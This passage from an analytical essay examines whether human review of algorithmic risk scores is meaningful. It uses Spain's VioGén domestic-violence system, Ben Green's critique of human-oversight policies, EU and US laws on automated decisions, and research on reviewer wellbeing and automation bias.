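Spanish officials told the Times that police accept about 95% of the scores. Eticas gives the same figure but takes it from a 2014 study, so it may be out of date. Officers can raise a level but not lower it.

Neither a 95% acceptance rate nor light editing of a copilot's drafts proves that people have stopped thinking. Officers also couldn't lower a score they thought was too high. A better test would compare women with the same original score. If those whose risk level officers raised later suffered more violence than the others, the officers were noticing something the software missed. Any extra protection those women received would hide some of this difference by preventing some of the violence.

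The investigation also examined judicial reports on 98 women who were killed after VioGén had scored them. VioGén had rated 55 of them (56%) at negligible or low risk, but those two levels contained roughly 90% of active cases in the years for which Eticas gives figures. If the same was true when police scored these women, the other 10% of cases accounted for 44% of the deaths, and a woman rated at medium risk or above was about seven times as likely to be killed as one rated lower. The score therefore seems to help identify women in greater danger, even though most of the women killed had been rated at negligible or low risk.

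Spain's Interior Ministry objects that some killings happened more than a year after the first assessment or were committed by a different partner. It also points out that homicide is too rare to predict accurately. Since 2019, VioGén has had a second scale for homicide risk, with a reported sensitivity of 84% and specificity of 60%. About 0.03% of the women in the system have been killed. At that rate, only about one warning in 1,600 would be followed by a killing.

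Less extreme violence is much more common. According to the ministry, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm. The ministry also says repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to 15% since 2007. VioGén may account for some of that fall, but there was no comparison group, and much else about Spanish policing and law changed over those years.

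Eticas reports that 71 of 126 women killed after going to the police had no protection order, and counts these as cases where the system missed the danger. But judges grant those orders, so the figure measures the whole process, not just the software or the officers.

Judges should be an independent check on risk scores, but they may rely on the scores themselves. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman reported a violent attack by her husband, and VioGén, Spain's risk assessment system for domestic violence, put her at negligible risk. A judge refused a restraining order, citing her husband's lack of a criminal record and the score, which was based on a form completed by another official. Her husband killed her about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a case against the state.

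Officers may gain more from better interviews than from greater suspicion of the software. Eticas interviewed a small, unrepresentative sample of women, and more than 80% described problems with the questionnaire, such as having to answer while in shock. One woman, Luz, told the Times that VioGén repeatedly rated her as low risk because she was too frightened and ashamed to tell the police everything. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her risk level rose to extreme and she got round-the-clock protection.

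### What the new version changed

The police moved to VioGén 2 in October 2024, and *Instrucción 1/2025* (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025) set new rules for using it from the end of June 2025. The rules abolish the "no appreciable risk" level, partly because some women at that level later suffered serious attacks. Officers have up to 72 hours to complete the first assessment, which gives them time to replace "don't know" answers. They must tell the woman her risk level and the main reasons for it. They must reassess her regularly, within 72 hours if her risk is extreme and within 60 or 90 days if it is low, depending on whether a court has imposed any measures.

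These changes are useful, but the officer's role in the decision is much the same. Under the rules, the officer makes the final decision and can agree or disagree with the software. In practice, the officer still sees the automatic level before deciding and still can't lower it.

Removing the lowest risk level also changed the labels more than the distribution of cases. In 2021, 87% of active cases were at negligible or low risk. *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* (Elia, 2026) gives ministry figures for 31 October 2026, when 89,541 of 106,992 active cases (84%) were at low risk and 20 were at extreme risk. These figures don't show how often officers now raise a level, which would be the simplest sign of whether the new rules have changed their behaviour.

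Partners or former partners had killed 47 women in Spain in 2026 by late November. Thirteen had been the subject of earlier reports, and eight had restraining orders in force. More careful review of scores could not have helped most of the others, because the police had no report to assess. For the eight with restraining orders, somebody had already recognised the danger, but the protection failed.

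Staffing limits what any review can achieve. A police union told the Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 women. Bolaños (2026) reports in *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas* that the specialist units assessing victims are overloaded or don't yet exist. The prosecutor she interviewed nevertheless called VioGén 2 a "good" tool.

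### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require a person to oversee government software. Green's argument has four steps:

1. Governments allow risky software on the condition that a person oversees it.
2. This only makes the software safe if people can recognise its mistakes and correct them.
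3. Experiments show that people usually can't do this reliably.
4. The requirement therefore makes flawed software look acceptable without fixing it, and shifts blame from the institution to the person at the screen.

The last step resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, but Green mainly criticises the rule-makers. A legislature that might have rejected a risk score can approve it because "an officer makes the final decision".

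Green proposes two requirements before a public body can use such software. The body must first show that software is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the human oversight it plans. The public, or its representatives, must then be able to examine and approve that justification. Under this proposal, the ministry would have had to publish evidence that officers improve VioGén's scores. Instead, according to the Times, it has refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm.

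The best evidence against Green's third step comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a period when a technical fault gave staff some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They didn't know about the fault, but they could see the details of the call and the family's records. This shows that experienced staff with their own information can catch some errors, but not that an officer with a tired witness and a long queue would.

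Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that a person may be in the loop for reasons other than correcting errors, such as treating those affected with dignity or slowing down a drastic action. They say lawmakers should state which job the person is there to do and provide what that job requires. I think this is compatible with Green, since a government would still need evidence that the person can do the job.

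Green's proposal also has practical limits. Rejecting a flawed score returns the decision to unaided people, and the evidence on clinicians' predictions suggests they may do worse. The public can also approve a bad system. And the proposal covers governments, whereas a private company can release a chatbot to a billion people without any legislature's approval. Still, it is reasonable to demand evidence from companies too. Even without a law requiring it, OpenAI could publish how often its reviewers recognise dangerous cases.

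### What the law requires

Some laws on human involvement require a person to make the decision, some require that a person be able to intervene, and some require only that the user have a way to reach a person.

| Law | Start date | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Originally August 2026; the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027 | A person able to intervene |
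| GDPR, Article 22 | May 2018 | A person involved in the decision, with exceptions that require a person to be reachable |
| Illinois law on AI in therapy | August 2025 | A licensed professional who decides |
| California law on companion chatbots | January 2026 | A crisis service the user can reach |
| UK replacement for Article 22 | February 2026 | For most fully automated decisions, a person reachable afterwards |

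Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 generally doesn't require anyone to approve each output, so it allows the supervision by interruption described earlier. The exception is identifying people by biometric data, which usually needs confirmation by two people.

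Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, argues that this duty fails in practice because it assumes that staff have enough time, technical knowledge and institutional support to contradict the software. An official who departs from the score has to justify it and takes the blame if things go wrong, while one who follows it can blame the procedure. One of the paper's examples is an officer who lowers an abuser's risk level, which can't be done by overruling a VioGén score. But the general point about incentives is convincing, and raising a level also gives overstretched colleagues more work.

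Article 14 may not cover VioGén. The Act lists police tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime as high-risk, but only if they count as AI. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, reads the Act's definition as requiring a system that can adapt after its release, which would exclude VioGén. According to the 2025 Spanish rules, VioGén 2 doesn't learn from its results. However, the Act's wording is only that an AI system "may" adapt, so a court could disagree. It would be odd to require human oversight of a learning system but not of a fixed formula doing the same job.

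The Act also limits emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data such as faces and voices. Since February 2025 it has banned emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and adding a human reviewer does not make a banned use legal. Elsewhere, emotion recognition is generally classed as high-risk, and users must be told about it. Because the definition depends on biometric data, these limits don't cover software that looks for anger or despair in a typed message.

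Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises, with tighter conditions for health and other sensitive data. If a company relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

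Adding an employee who clicks "approve" may not be enough to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. In the *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR doesn't cover police work like VioGén's, which falls under a separate directive with a similar rule. If a court applied the same reasoning there, a 95% acceptance rate would count against the ministry.

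The UK's replacement for Article 22 explicitly treats a decision as solely automated unless a person had "meaningful" involvement. But it permits more automated decisions than Article 22 did, provided people can object and obtain human intervention afterwards. It keeps stricter limits for sensitive data.

The Illinois law goes furthest. It bars software from making independent therapeutic decisions, holding therapeutic conversations with clients, or detecting their emotions or mental states. A licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan that software generates. The law exempts peer support and religious counselling, so it would probably leave a service like Koko alone. It also doesn't specify how carefully the professional must read the plan, and the studies of copilots suggest that this matters.

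California's law requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for suicidal users, including referral to a crisis line or text service, but it doesn't require an employee to read the conversation. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many referrals they made. The count won't show how many users contacted the service or got an answer.

None of these laws would clearly have changed OpenAI's decision about the Tumbler Ridge account, which people did review. The laws mostly regulate whether a person is present, and do much less to regulate the quality of that person's judgement.

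### What the work does to reviewers

Reviewers can't exercise judgement for long if the job makes them ill. Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2024) surveyed 213 content moderators, who check material that users post online, about their distress, secondary trauma and well-being. More than a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress. The more often moderators saw distressing material, the more distress and symptoms of secondary trauma they had. A survey at one point in time can't prove that the material caused the symptoms, but the pattern is what one would expect if it did.

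More alarming figures come from lawsuits. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that a psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in more than 140 former Facebook moderators in Kenya. They were suing over their working conditions, so the figure doesn't show how common PTSD is among moderators in general. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a claim by moderators in the United States.

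Crisis work carries similar risks. Lilly and Allen (2015) surveyed 808 emergency call-takers in the United States and estimated that 18% to 25% probably had PTSD, depending on how the questionnaire was scored. Kitchingman and colleagues (2018) reviewed research on telephone crisis supporters and found signs of distress and burnout, but the studies were few and mostly weak. Emergency call-takers also handle fires and accidents, so their PTSD rates may not apply to a text helpline.

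Better classifiers could make the job harder on reviewers. A reviewer who reads messages at random sees mostly harmless ones, but if she reads only flagged messages, half of them may be real crises. Mixing in harmless cases would give her some relief, but people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Shorter shifts on the worst material avoid that trade-off, although I know of no good trial of them with crisis reviewers.

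Researchers have tested ways to protect people who review images. At Google, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) changed how images appeared to working reviewers and measured their mood before and after. Showing images in greyscale significantly reduced the emotional impact, but reviewers found fully blurred images hard to work with. Das, Dang and Lease (2020) let online workers reveal parts of a blurred image as needed, which reduced their exposure without making them slower or less accurate. Neither method helps reviewers who must read a suicidal message in full.

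Employers often offer moderators counselling, but there is little controlled evidence on how well it protects them. A Cochrane review by Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002) found that one common approach, a single session of psychological debriefing after a traumatic event, didn't prevent PTSD, and one trial suggested it could increase the risk. The participants were mostly accident and crime victims, not reviewers, but the result is a good reason not to make such sessions compulsory after a bad case.

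### Conditions that someone could check

A regulator, a journalist or the company itself could test whether human review is real by checking seven conditions.

| Condition | How to check it | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time per case | Compare decision times with the time needed to read the file | Some |
| Information the machine lacks | List what the reviewer can see or ask that the software can't | Yes, though seeing the score can reduce the benefit |
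| Authority to overrule | Count overruled scores in each direction and see what happened to the staff responsible | Indirect |
| Judgement recorded before the score appears | Examine the time stamps | Yes, with mixed effects on accuracy |
| Planted test cases | Measure the share that reviewers catch | Some, from other kinds of work |
| Independent second readers | Check whether the second reader can see the first answer | Simulations using real answers |
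| Feedback on outcomes | Count the closed cases whose results reach the reviewer | Suggestive, but not randomised |

Time helps people depart from a machine's suggestion. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi et al., 2022) found that participants with more time relied less on an AI's wrong answers. No experiment shows how many minutes a reviewer needs for a suicidal message or a domestic violence report, so a service would have to test its own staff to find out. Decision times can still reveal the most cursory reviews, as they can with drafted replies.

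The case for giving reviewers extra information is strong, because the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did better when they had clinical histories that the AI lacked. VioGén's officers have an advantage over a chatbot company's reviewers because they can question the woman and visit the neighbours, but they apparently didn't use that advantage in Hemid's case.

Authority is harder to test in a laboratory, and the closest evidence I know of concerns accountability. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students using an automated aid made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for accuracy or overall performance, but not when they were accountable for other things, such as speed. An employer who mainly measures cases per hour is therefore holding reviewers accountable for the wrong thing. VioGén's rule against lowering a score is a defensible safeguard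 against careless reassurance, but it gives officers only half the authority that "final decision" implies.

Several experiments support making people decide before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that forced 199 participants to think for themselves, including one in which they decided first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, although participants liked them less. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people judge fictional defendants with help from a supposed AI. Wrong advice did more damage when people saw it before making their own judgement than after. Agudo told the Times that people using systems like VioGén should also decide first.

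But deciding first can make people stubborn. When Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists decide before seeing the AI's answer, the radiologists agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. A service could avoid this with the tie-breaking scheme that Berger, Analytis and colleagues simulated, in which nobody asks the reviewer to reconsider. Recording the first answer is worthwhile even if it doesn't improve decisions, because it lets the service measure what its reviewers add. The Spanish police could do this now by having officers enter a level before the software displays one.

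Planted cases measure how much reviewers catch and may also keep them alert. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) found that people who had experienced an automated aid's failures during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though some still followed it when it was wrong. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback reduced the misses that occur when targets are rare. Both studies used simulated tasks, so they support but don't prove the idea that planted cases would keep crisis reviewers alert.

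A small number of planted cases can give a misleading picture of a reviewer's accuracy. A reviewer who catches all 20 could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Pooling results across a team gives a more precise estimate and makes the test less threatening to individual reviewers. The planted cases should be fictional, and the service must remove them before anyone alerts a relative or sends the police. Staff should know that these tests happen, but not which cases are planted.

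Feedback is probably the condition services neglect most often. Under the 2025 Spanish rules, specialist police units must send VioGén's central administration a report on every homicide or attempted homicide in a domestic violence case. These reports could improve the formula over time. The officer who left the woman's rating at low risk should also get the report, along with reports on women who stayed safe, because an officer who hears only about the deaths may learn to raise every score.
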